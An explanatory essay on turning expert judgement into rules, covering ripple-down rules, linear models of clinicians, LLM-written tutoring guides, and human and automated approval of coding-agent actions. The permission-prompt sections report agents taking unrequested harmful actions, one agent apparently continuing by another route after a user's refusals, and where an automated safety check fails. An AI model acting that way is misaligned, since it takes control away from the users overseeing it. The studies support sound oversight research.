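Members of the PEIRS group and their associates founded Pacific Knowledge Systems to sell the method to laboratories. Compton has a small shareholding. *Industrial Applications*, relying on the company's own material, counts more than 90 sites, 800 sets of rules and 28 million patient reports a year. The largest set has about 16,000 rules.

The median time to add a rule is a minute or two, because by then the pathologist has already noticed what is unusual about the case and only has to select it. One laboratory's yearly records are consistent with this. Its rules grew to 3,000 over eight years, with about 28 hours of work in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year, which is at most about 98 hours in total, or two minutes per rule. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) analyses the company's activity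 logs and shows that experts kept adding rules for years, and did so just as quickly when the set was large or old. This is clearly faster than interviews, but the times don't include reading reports to find the errors.

YAWL, an open-source workflow language, uses ripple-down rules to make decisions at particular points of a workflow. *Paul Compton's home page* describes placing the rules around a second system as a layer of corrections, so that the system's answer stands unless a rule gives a different one. Compton cites a 2009 project on duplicate invoices and a 2023 project on credit risk, in which experts' rules corrected a machine-learning model where it had too few training examples. He says the second system could be anything that processes cases. That would include a language model, but an expert would then often have to identify a difference between two pieces of free text, which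 is harder to turn into a reliable condition than "takes thyroxine".

### Testing the rules against machine learning

A rule written in a minute could still be a bad one. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* called for an experiment to test whether tools such as ripple-down rules were effective. Kang, Preston and Compton ran such an experiment in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. They used thyroid results and positions from chess and tic-tac-toe, and replaced the human expert with a program that had learned its own rules from all the data. Whenever the growing system made an error, this simulated expert supplied the right answer and picked the distinguishing features. The researchers then measured the system's errors on the quarter of the cases they had set aside.

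With a reasonably competent simulated expert, the corrected rules did about as well as rules that a machine-learning program derived from the same cases. Machine learning did slightly better once it had many cases. Results were worse when the simulated expert picked features at random, so the choice of features matters. But the experiment couldn't show how well a human would choose them. The simulated expert had also learned from the test cases, which may have helped it pick useful features.

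An IBM project gives some evidence about human reasons. It compared ripple-down rules with a commercial tool and two statistical methods for cleaning up Indian street addresses. All four performed similarly on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, but the rules did much better than the others on addresses from across India. *Industrial Applications* attributes this to the rule writers' understanding of what an address should look like, which seems plausible, though the comparison didn't isolate that cause.

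### Exceptions to exceptions, and rules from one expert

Rule 2 will also need an exception. If a patient started taking thyroxine two weeks ago, TSH can still be high because it takes several weeks to settle, and a comment about missed tablets would be wrong. Each exception is easy to write, but after several, nobody can state the laboratory's policy on high TSH without reading the whole branch. Richards reports that in tests, corrections usually went only two or three rules deep, which suggests long chains are uncommon.

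The later version of the method, which Pacific Knowledge Systems uses, can attach several independent comments to one report. This removes the duplication that limited PEIRS, but because the software follows every branch that fits, two branches may produce the same wrong comment and each will need an exception. In commercial versions, the pathologist can write the first exception and have the software copy it to the other branches. New rules also get a stricter test, because many stored cases may reach them. The software shows these cases one at a time, and the pathologist adds conditions until the rule excludes all those that should not get the new comment, which usually takes two or three cases.

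All these checks compare an expert's decisions with the same expert's earlier ones. If the pathologist who built the rules held a mistaken view of borderline results, the software would apply it consistently and protect it from later changes. A second pathologist could disagree and add exceptions, but the method has no step for settling who is right or for comparing the comments with what happened to the patients. Richards writes that a doctor effectively receives a report reviewed by two experts, one human and one machine. The machine may catch a lapse of attention, but its review is not independent because its rules came from the laboratory's own pathologists.

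### Errors that nobody notices

A wrong comment changes the rules only if a pathologist sees it and recognises the error. At St Vincent's, a pathologist checked PEIRS's comments, but Pacific Knowledge Systems' customers send out over 80% of patient-specific reports without human validation. Laboratories can set how much checking different reports get, but the unchecked reports yield no corrections, as with the loans that never reached an officer.

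Compton, Preston and colleagues tried to make the software identify the cases that need human review. For each path through the rules, their program records the range of values in past cases. It flags a new case on the same path if a value falls outside that range. In an early trial, a human expert rebuilt 600 rules with this feature switched on. The warnings caught every error, but about 40% of cases triggered an unnecessary warning. The expert said he could dismiss most of these for obvious reasons. For example, a TSH higher than any previously recorded is no reason to doubt that a thyroid is underactive.

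A larger test used 21,822 thyroid cases and a simulated expert. In the version closest to a laboratory that reads only flagged reports, the expert corrected an error only if the program had issued a warning. Warnings flagged 86% of the errors, and the errors they missed made up 0.4% of all cases. About 15% of cases triggered an unnecessary warning, so a person would have had to check about one case in six. This is a good result for a system that started with no rules. But the answers used as correct came from an older program, GARVAN-ES1, so any mistake it made counted as correct.

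In nearly all of the 47 missed errors that the researchers examined from another run, each value was only slightly abnormal and within the range already seen, but the combination required a different comment. A warning based on single values can't catch such a pattern. Checking pairs of values might, but the researchers expected that to produce more unnecessary warnings.

If no pathologist reads a report, the next person who could object to it is the doctor who ordered the test. Pacific Knowledge Systems' *Guide to Knowledge Builder 7.7* (2020) recommends that every report state that it was generated by decision support software and should not replace clinical judgement. But family doctors often want the report's comment because the results are hard to interpret, so they may not be able to tell when the comment is wrong.

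## Experiments in recovering expert judgement from expert decisions

The pathologists in Sydney wrote their rules one at a time, each after a comment had gone wrong. Another approach is to collect a few hundred of the experts' decisions and fit a rule to them, without asking the experts for their reasons. When psychologists tried this in the 1960s, the fitted rule often did better than the expert whose decisions it came from.

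### Clinicians against models of themselves

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Staff had diagnosed roughly half the patients as clearly psychotic and the rest as clearly neurotic. Each record included 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire about symptoms and attitudes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only these scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

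For each psychologist, Goldberg then fitted a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the 11 scores. He chose the weights that came closest to reproducing that psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the true diagnoses to choose them, so any information about psychosis in the weights came from the psychologist.

Goldberg correlated the psychologists' ratings and the models' ratings with the diagnoses, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the models. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on, and the other four were behind by about 0.01 or less. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

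Modelling the expert brings only a small gain. A simple formula derived from true diagnoses reached 0.44, so an organisation that knows how its past cases turned out should use those outcomes. Goldberg proposed modelling the expert only where reliable outcomes are unavailable.

### Why a copy can beat the original

The explanation is in an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

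- r_a is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth.
- R_e measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the truth.
- R_s measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings.
- G is the agreement between the judge's weighted sum and the best one.
- C is the agreement between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It captures any valid insight into patterns that a weighted sum misses.

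The model applies its weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G × R_e. For the average psychologist, G was 0.68 and R_e was 0.46, which gives the model an accuracy of 0.31. The psychologist's R_s was 0.77, which reduces the first term to 0.24. The second term adds 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.05. The total of 0.29 matches the observed 0.28 apart from rounding.

Departing from their own weights therefore lowered the psychologists' accuracy by about 0.07 through errors and raised it by about 0.05 through insight. Some departures reflected insight, but others came from boredom, fatigue or distraction, and on this task the errors outweighed the insight. This is surprising because psychologists at the time believed the diagnosis depended on complicated patterns among the scores that a plain sum would miss.

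Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a still higher correlation, 0.35. A model of this average scored slightly lower, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random error, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost some of the psychologists' insight. But averaging requires all 29 people to judge every case, which few organisations could manage.

### Equal weights do better than the expert's weights

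Goldberg's result seems to show that the model extracts the expert's policy from the noise around it. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), tested that reading by replacing the experts' weights with random ones. He and a colleague put all the variables on a common scale and kept only the direction of each, so that a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. They drew 10,000 sets of weights for each task, and also tried giving every variable the same weight. The table shows the correlations with the true outcome:

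| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

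Random weights did about as well as the experts' weights, and equal weights did better on every task. The experts contributed knowledge of which variables matter and in which direction. In Dawes's view, people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did.

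Loan officers once looked like an exception to the pattern that models of experts' judgements predict better than the experts. In a 1976 study, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the models of their judgements classified 72% correctly. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, some of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modelled. Dawes adds that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

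### The broken leg

The standard objection is that a formula can't allow for a rare fact that settles the case. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began this line of research, gave the best-known example. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays at home.

None of the comparisons above tests this objection, because the people worked from the same numbers as the formula. Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients, so they could not have noticed a broken leg. Dawes's claim is therefore limited to cases where the person and the formula use the same codable information.

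He argues that people see too many "broken legs", cases that seem to justify overriding the formula. They remember the applicant with poor scores who did brilliantly and forget the ones who failed as predicted. It is also easy to miss that when a department admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent, it must reject someone with a higher score, who might have shown an equal talent if anyone had looked for it.

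This suggests giving the loan officer a narrower job. If she reweighs income and credit score herself, she will probably do worse than a simple sum. Her time is better spent looking for facts the form leaves out, and the bank can later check whether the loans she approved because of those facts were repaid.

### From tutors' replies to written advice

A set of weights that ranks applicants can't show a new employee what to write to a customer. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried to recover that kind of skill from online mathematics tutoring conversations. Each conversation ends with a student's mistake and is paired with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. In one, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the student answers that he has ten left. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The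 expert also praises it and suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike ate.

The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 320 of these conversations and asked it to write out the experts' thinking as steps. It produced eight, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions, giving an example and ending with encouragement. They compared these with a three-step framework that an earlier team had built from interviews with four expert tutors. Its steps are to infer the type of error, choose a strategy from a list and identify the intention behind that strategy.

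They tested the guides in two ways. First, GPT-4o used each guide to respond to students' mistakes in 122 new conversations. Then about 450 novices recruited online read one of the guides, or none, and wrote five replies each. GPT-4o graded every reply from 0 to 10 on usefulness and caring, and also graded its own replies on sounding human.

| Guide | GPT-4o's gain over no guide | Novices' distance behind the experts |
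|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Interviews with experts | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o, with conversations, limited to three steps | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Novices with the eight-step guide scored about as high as the experts, and clearly higher than novices with the interview guide. But nearly all of their advantage over the other novices was in caring. The two novice groups didn't differ significantly on usefulness, meaning whether a reply helps students find and correct their own mistake. The eight-step guide tells tutors to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, which is easy to do, and about 60% of its readers opened with something like "Great job". In the cookie example, though, the novice had already praised the student, and the drawing distinguished the expert's reply.

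The format of the guide may matter as much as its source. The interview framework lists many options, including encouragement, while the eight steps are instructions a beginner can follow in order. When GPT-4o was given the same conversations but limited to three steps, its guide helped novices no more than the interview guide did. The interviews may have captured more expertise than novices could use in that form.

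The grades are also open to doubt. The experts' actual replies scored only about 0.04 higher than the replies GPT-4o wrote without a guide, so a high score may have little to do with expert teaching. Eight people with tutoring experience graded a sample, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The study didn't measure whether any student learned more.

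Cho and colleagues made two further comparisons that bear on whether the model had recovered expertise. General tutoring tips that apply to any subject scored about as well overall as the eight steps, though the steps scored higher on usefulness. When the researchers repeated the first test with two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, both models' guides beat the interview guide, but guides written with the conversations were no longer significantly better than guides written without them. Those models may have learned enough about tutoring in training to write good advice without studying these experts. A firm whose experts do something unusual might get fluent general advice and mistake it for the experts' method.

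### What a manual leaves out

Many organisations have written procedures, but staff fill the gaps from experience. In *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, Nakayama, Sota and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model turns such a procedure into instructions for an AI agent. Their example is a manual for approving expenses under $250 that doesn't state whether an expense of exactly $250 qualifies, or where the agent can find the manager's address. A developer corrects the agent's instructions, but the company loses those corrections if it later raises the limit to $300 and generates the instructions again.

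The IBM Japan researchers save the corrections separately. Software compares the instructions before and after the developer's edits and extracts what the developer added. Business rules, such as how to treat an amount of exactly $250, go into the manual after a person approves them. Technical details go into a second document of "contextual knowledge". The model then writes new instructions from the two documents alone. In an early version of the test, the expense manual grew from 21 lines to 72, and the two documents together came to about 446 lines.

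The main measure is functional equivalence, which is whether the new instructions would lead to the same behaviour as the developer's corrected ones. The researchers adapted eight workflows from examples on the job site Indeed and generated new instructions three times for each. A language model then compared each of the 24 results with the developer's version. It judged 12% equivalent without supporting material, and 58% when it was also given the contextual document and a report on which details recurred across runs.

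The rise from 12% to 58% therefore came from the judging, because the extra material let the judge accept differences it would otherwise have counted as failures. Some of those differences were probably harmless, so 12% may be too low. But when the researchers gave the judge only the contextual document, without the report, the figure was 29% (7 of 24). They acknowledge that 24 trials with one model are too few for firm conclusions.

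They also tested a case closer to the practical problem by revising the manuals in three ways. The saved knowledge already covered 79.5% of the new gaps, which a developer would otherwise have had to fill again. But software identified what was missing, and the developer supplied the answers rather than staff who did the work. There was no real office in which to test whether those answers were right.

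### What experts say, what they decide and what they add

Interviews with experts are a good way to learn which facts to look at. If Dawes is right, knowing this is most of what experts have to offer, and a list of relevant facts with equal weights may be a better first procedure than a long account of how to balance them. But experts tend to leave out what they do without thinking, and like Polanyi's cyclist, they may be wrong about how they do it.

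Decisions show what experts do even when they can't explain it, but many rules can fit the same decisions. In Dawes's example, a formula that counts the first of two unrelated scores double correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second double, so two officers with opposite priorities could rank most applicants similarly. A rule inferred from their decisions might fail on unusual applicants whose ranking depends on those priorities, and it can't use facts that nobody recorded.

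People make their most specific additions to a procedure after a failure, because they are looking at a particular case. Ripple-down rules depend on this. The method misses every failure that nobody notices, and it relies on the person correcting the output to apply a consistent standard, though graders' criteria can change as they work.

Past decisions also reflect the experts' prejudices. Goldberg quotes a warning from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception, a model of their judgements will reproduce it. A mistaken weight lowers G in the equation, and removing inconsistency does not correct that weight. It may even harm some applicants, since an inconsistent selector sometimes lets through a person whom a consistent formula would always reject.

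At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, a member of staff wrote a program that chose applicants for interview by imitating the selectors' earlier choices. According to a 1988 editorial in the AI Incident Database, he hoped it would save work and remove inconsistencies between staff. In December 1986, two senior lecturers reported that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European-sounding names. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records that the Commission for Racial Equality investigated, and that the school accepted the allegations as proven and revised its admissions procedures.

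## Permission prompts in coding agents

A program that imitates people's past decisions copies their prejudices, as the one at St George's did, and would also copy their inattention. Coding agents are a good place to measure inattention because one user may answer dozens of approval requests in a day and the software can log every answer.

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Suppose a user asks it to fix a failing test. The agent reads files without asking, then tries to run `rm -rf build`, which deletes a folder called "build" and everything in it. The software pauses and shows the command, and the user can approve it, refuse it or choose "don't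 ask again". To answer well, the user needs to know whether the folder holds anything the agent can't recreate, which the command doesn't show.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began replacing permission prompts with an automated check as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, and blocks actions that look dangerous and that the user hasn't authorised. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. The software goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

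### What users approve and what they reject

The 97% approval rate for permission prompts comes from usage figures that Anthropic published to justify the change. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. The rates differ partly because most single commands are harmless. Users also know best whether a plan describes the work they wanted, while reviewing a command requires a technical judgement about one line. The 39% rejection rate shows that the same users will say no when the question makes sense to them, but given these differences, it is not the share of dangerous commands they would catch if they paid attention.

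Many users had already removed the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were practically as broad. For example, a rule that permits any Python command is broader than it looks, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

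*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the company, found similar habits in interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because people tend to flatter themselves in surveys. But 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and a single approval rate doesn't show this difference.

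Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because users may approve requests out of fatigue or to meet a deadline. Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee said that after he refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but carried on by another route, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit he had tried to set. The software can't determine from a single refusal whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

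### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out how many dangerous commands people would stop. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also put the same commands through the automated check.

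| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In Anthropic's test, human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only the tester or only the check stopped a command, and how often both or neither did can be found by subtraction. Testers who saw the command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat.

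Chance can't explain a gap this large, but the study's design may exaggerate it. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command went wrong. A programmer who has to answer for a damaged database might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than someone working alone. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it doesn't explain how it chose the commands. If the commands resembled the examples its engineers had used to develop the check, 89% is too high.

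An earlier test by Anthropic suggests the figure is roughly right. Its engineers collected 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive people working on their own projects do stop such actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

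An independent experiment produced a different ranking of people and automation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence.

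Standing rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than step-by-step approval and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. People who approved each action therefore did slightly better than the automated reviewer, though the difference could be chance. The group using standing rules set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in that group.

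Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, more than a third of them unwanted, so they had reason to stay alert. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also caught many of a machine's errors. The 13.6% figure is probably a fair estimate when dangerous requests are rare in a long run of routine prompts, as they usually are with coding agents, but it isn't a general measure of human review.

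In April 2026, 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) asked for approval while running. Wang, Li and Tian accept that the prompts wear people out, but defend keeping people involved because only users know what they meant. If someone writes "clean up old branches", a model can't tell from the words whether that includes the copies colleagues share on a server. Anthropic's engineers found the same weakness in their check. In most of the misses they examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

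Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. Its engineers had earlier written that the check does not replace careful human review of such changes.

### Watching and interrupting

A user who stops approving each step can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used usage data to compare Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

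Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong rather than approving each step. The figures fit that conclusion, but interruptions would increase somewhat even if users paid less attention than before. People who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse a prompt instead. Once the prompts are gone, they can object only by interrupting. The users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start.

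Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some users had received enough help. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, which don't show how many interruptions prevented harm. Interrupting also requires someone to be watching, and a deletion can finish before anyone reacts.

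Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Most of its questions were about the work, such as which approach to choose (35%), and only 11% were requests for approval or confirmation. Like the plans that users so often reject, these questions require input that only the user can supply.

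### When a prompt is worth its cost

Without a prompt, the expected loss from a command is the chance that it does harm multiplied by the size of the loss. A reviewer who catches some of the harmful commands removes that share of the expected loss. In return, the reviewer spends time on every prompt and sometimes refuses a command that was fine, which delays the work. A prompt therefore pays when:

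chance of harm × catch rate × loss > cost of review time + cost of wrong refusals

If a command has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $10 per command. At $90 an hour, a reviewer's time costs 2.5 cents a second. All three assumed figures (the chance, the loss and the hourly rate) are illustrative. The last column shows how long a review could take before it cost more than it saved, assuming the reviewer never wrongly refused a command.

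| Catch rate | Observed for | Loss avoided per command | Equivalent review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | testers after 50 or more prompts | $0.50 | 20 seconds |
| 13.6% | all testers | $1.36 | 54 seconds |
| 89% | automated check | $8.90 | about 6 minutes |

Even a tired reviewer who clicks "approve" after three seconds costs about 8 cents and saves 50 cents on average. But the prompt can still be a worse choice than the automated check, which saves $8.90 and needs only a little computing.

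It is more useful to measure what a person adds once the check is running. In Anthropic's study, the testers stopped six commands that the check had allowed, or 0.57% of all the dangerous ones. If a dangerous command causes a $10,000 loss, that extra protection is worth about 6 cents per command, enough to pay for two seconds of attention. If the command could destroy a production database and cost $1 million, the same protection would be worth $5.70, or nearly four minutes. This calculation supports Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes. It probably understates the benefit, because a person who sees only a few serious requests should catch more than those testers did.

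The chance of harm varies widely between commands. A prompt before a command that only lists files takes time without preventing any harm. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, though Claude classified the actions and couldn't see the full context of each one. If the estimate is roughly right, an organisation could require approval for nearly all irreversible actions and still rarely interrupt people.

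The formula treats each command separately, but in a long task an early mistake can spoil every later step that depends on it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes the time needed to find the faulty step, correct it and redo the later ones. Its model places checkpoints to minimize the expected total time. When 48 people supervised agents and corrected the agents' mistakes, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. The model accounts for time but not damage, so it is better suited to work that people can redo than to payments or deletions.

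### A limited supply of attention

Each prompt may also make reviewers less likely to catch problems in later ones. Turan (2026) simulated this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 actions a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be difficult. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity, a set number of requests. Its reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability reaches 20% by the 65th request.

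| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring fewer actions for review was safer in each case, even though some dangerous ones then ran unreviewed. But this follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured in people. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests a different curve, and a shorter queue alone would not have made them reliable.

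The same actions show how hard it is to agree on what deserves a prompt. A language model played three reviewers and, in each role, sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval and forbidden. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) among the three was 0.52. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Roles written to differ will produce disagreement, so the 0.52 is at best a rough guide to how far real programmers would disagree.

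### Four versions of an approval screen

Permission prompts may fail partly because of what they show, and not only because users are tired. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

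The researchers kept the cases and the reviewers' task the same and changed only the screen. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the screen, and each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
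| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The fourth screen quotes the user's instruction and shows the combined effect, which is that the agent is about to send the auditor an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. This description links to the supporting log entries. The reviewer decides whether sending the attachment would break the instruction.

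Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts, and the further gain from rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, the fourth screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

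The cost formula shows when the extra reading is worthwhile. The fourth screen takes 16.9 seconds longer than the first, or about 42 cents at the earlier rate. It also leads to 5.8 more wrong refusals per 100 harmless requests, which adds about 17 cents per request if each refusal wastes two minutes of work ($3). But its readers catch another 30.8% of unsafe requests. If approving an unsafe request leads to a $10,000 loss, the longer screen is worthwhile when more than about 1 request in 5,000 is unsafe. The real threshold is probably higher, because these volunteers expected trouble, unlike a programmer who sees hundreds of routine prompts.

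The consequence statement also has to be accurate. It always was in the user study, but in a separate test the underlying software flagged only 107 of 120 violations. If the statement omits a violation, automation bias could lead a reviewer to overlook it.

### Reviewing the finished task

A user can also review the whole job after the agent finishes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built a tool that turns the record of a completed task into a diagram of connected steps, similar to an n8n workflow. Clicking on a step shows its inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether finished tasks had succeeded. In 23 sessions they had the usual chat window with the request, a progress list and the results, and in another 23 they also had the diagram.

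Every task contained an error. People recognised this in 7 sessions with the chat window alone (30%) and in 15 with the diagram (65%). The benefit depended on the kind of error:

| Error | Found with chat only | Found with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepted an invented place as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Request sent two groups of news articles to the wrong destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
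| Request left out a separate list of non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent failed to filter out customer reviews already on file | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

A missing list appeared in the diagram as a missing branch, so people could see it at a glance. The diagram was little help with the invented place, which was just a word in a CV.

People were also right more often when they compared sources, for example by checking the original request against the output. They were right in 17 of 23 sessions when they did this, compared with 1 of 10 when they only looked at the results and 0 of 2 when they only looked at the diagram. They chose their own methods, so careful people may simply have been more likely to compare. One participant who missed the CV error saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the results, and assumed the task had worked.

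Every task contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the diagram also makes people reject good work, which the formula counts as wrong refusals. Review at this stage also comes too late for some errors. In the news task, the agent had already posted the wrong summaries to the team's chat channel.

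## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, review a family's records before recommending whether the county should investigate a report of neglect. Since August 2016, they have also had a computer-generated risk score. Some of these scores were wrong for about the first year and a half, and researchers later used the mistake to find out how much screeners relied on the scores.

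### From a phone call to a decision

State law requires an investigation of every report of child abuse. For less serious reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, the county can choose. These make up about four in five reports. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how the county handled them under the first version of the tool, from 2016 to 2018:

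1. A screener took the call, looked up the people involved in the county's records, and recommended whether to investigate.
2. The screener ran the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model trained on past reports. It predicted how likely each child was to be the subject of another report, or to enter foster care, within two years. The screen showed one number from 1 (lowest risk) to 20, which was the highest score for any child in the family.
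3. If a child scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen showed "mandatory screen-in" and the default was to investigate.
4. A supervisor read the file and made the final decision. Despite the label, the supervisor could override the default by recording a reason.

The caseworker who then visited the family never saw the score, so it couldn't directly influence what the investigation found.

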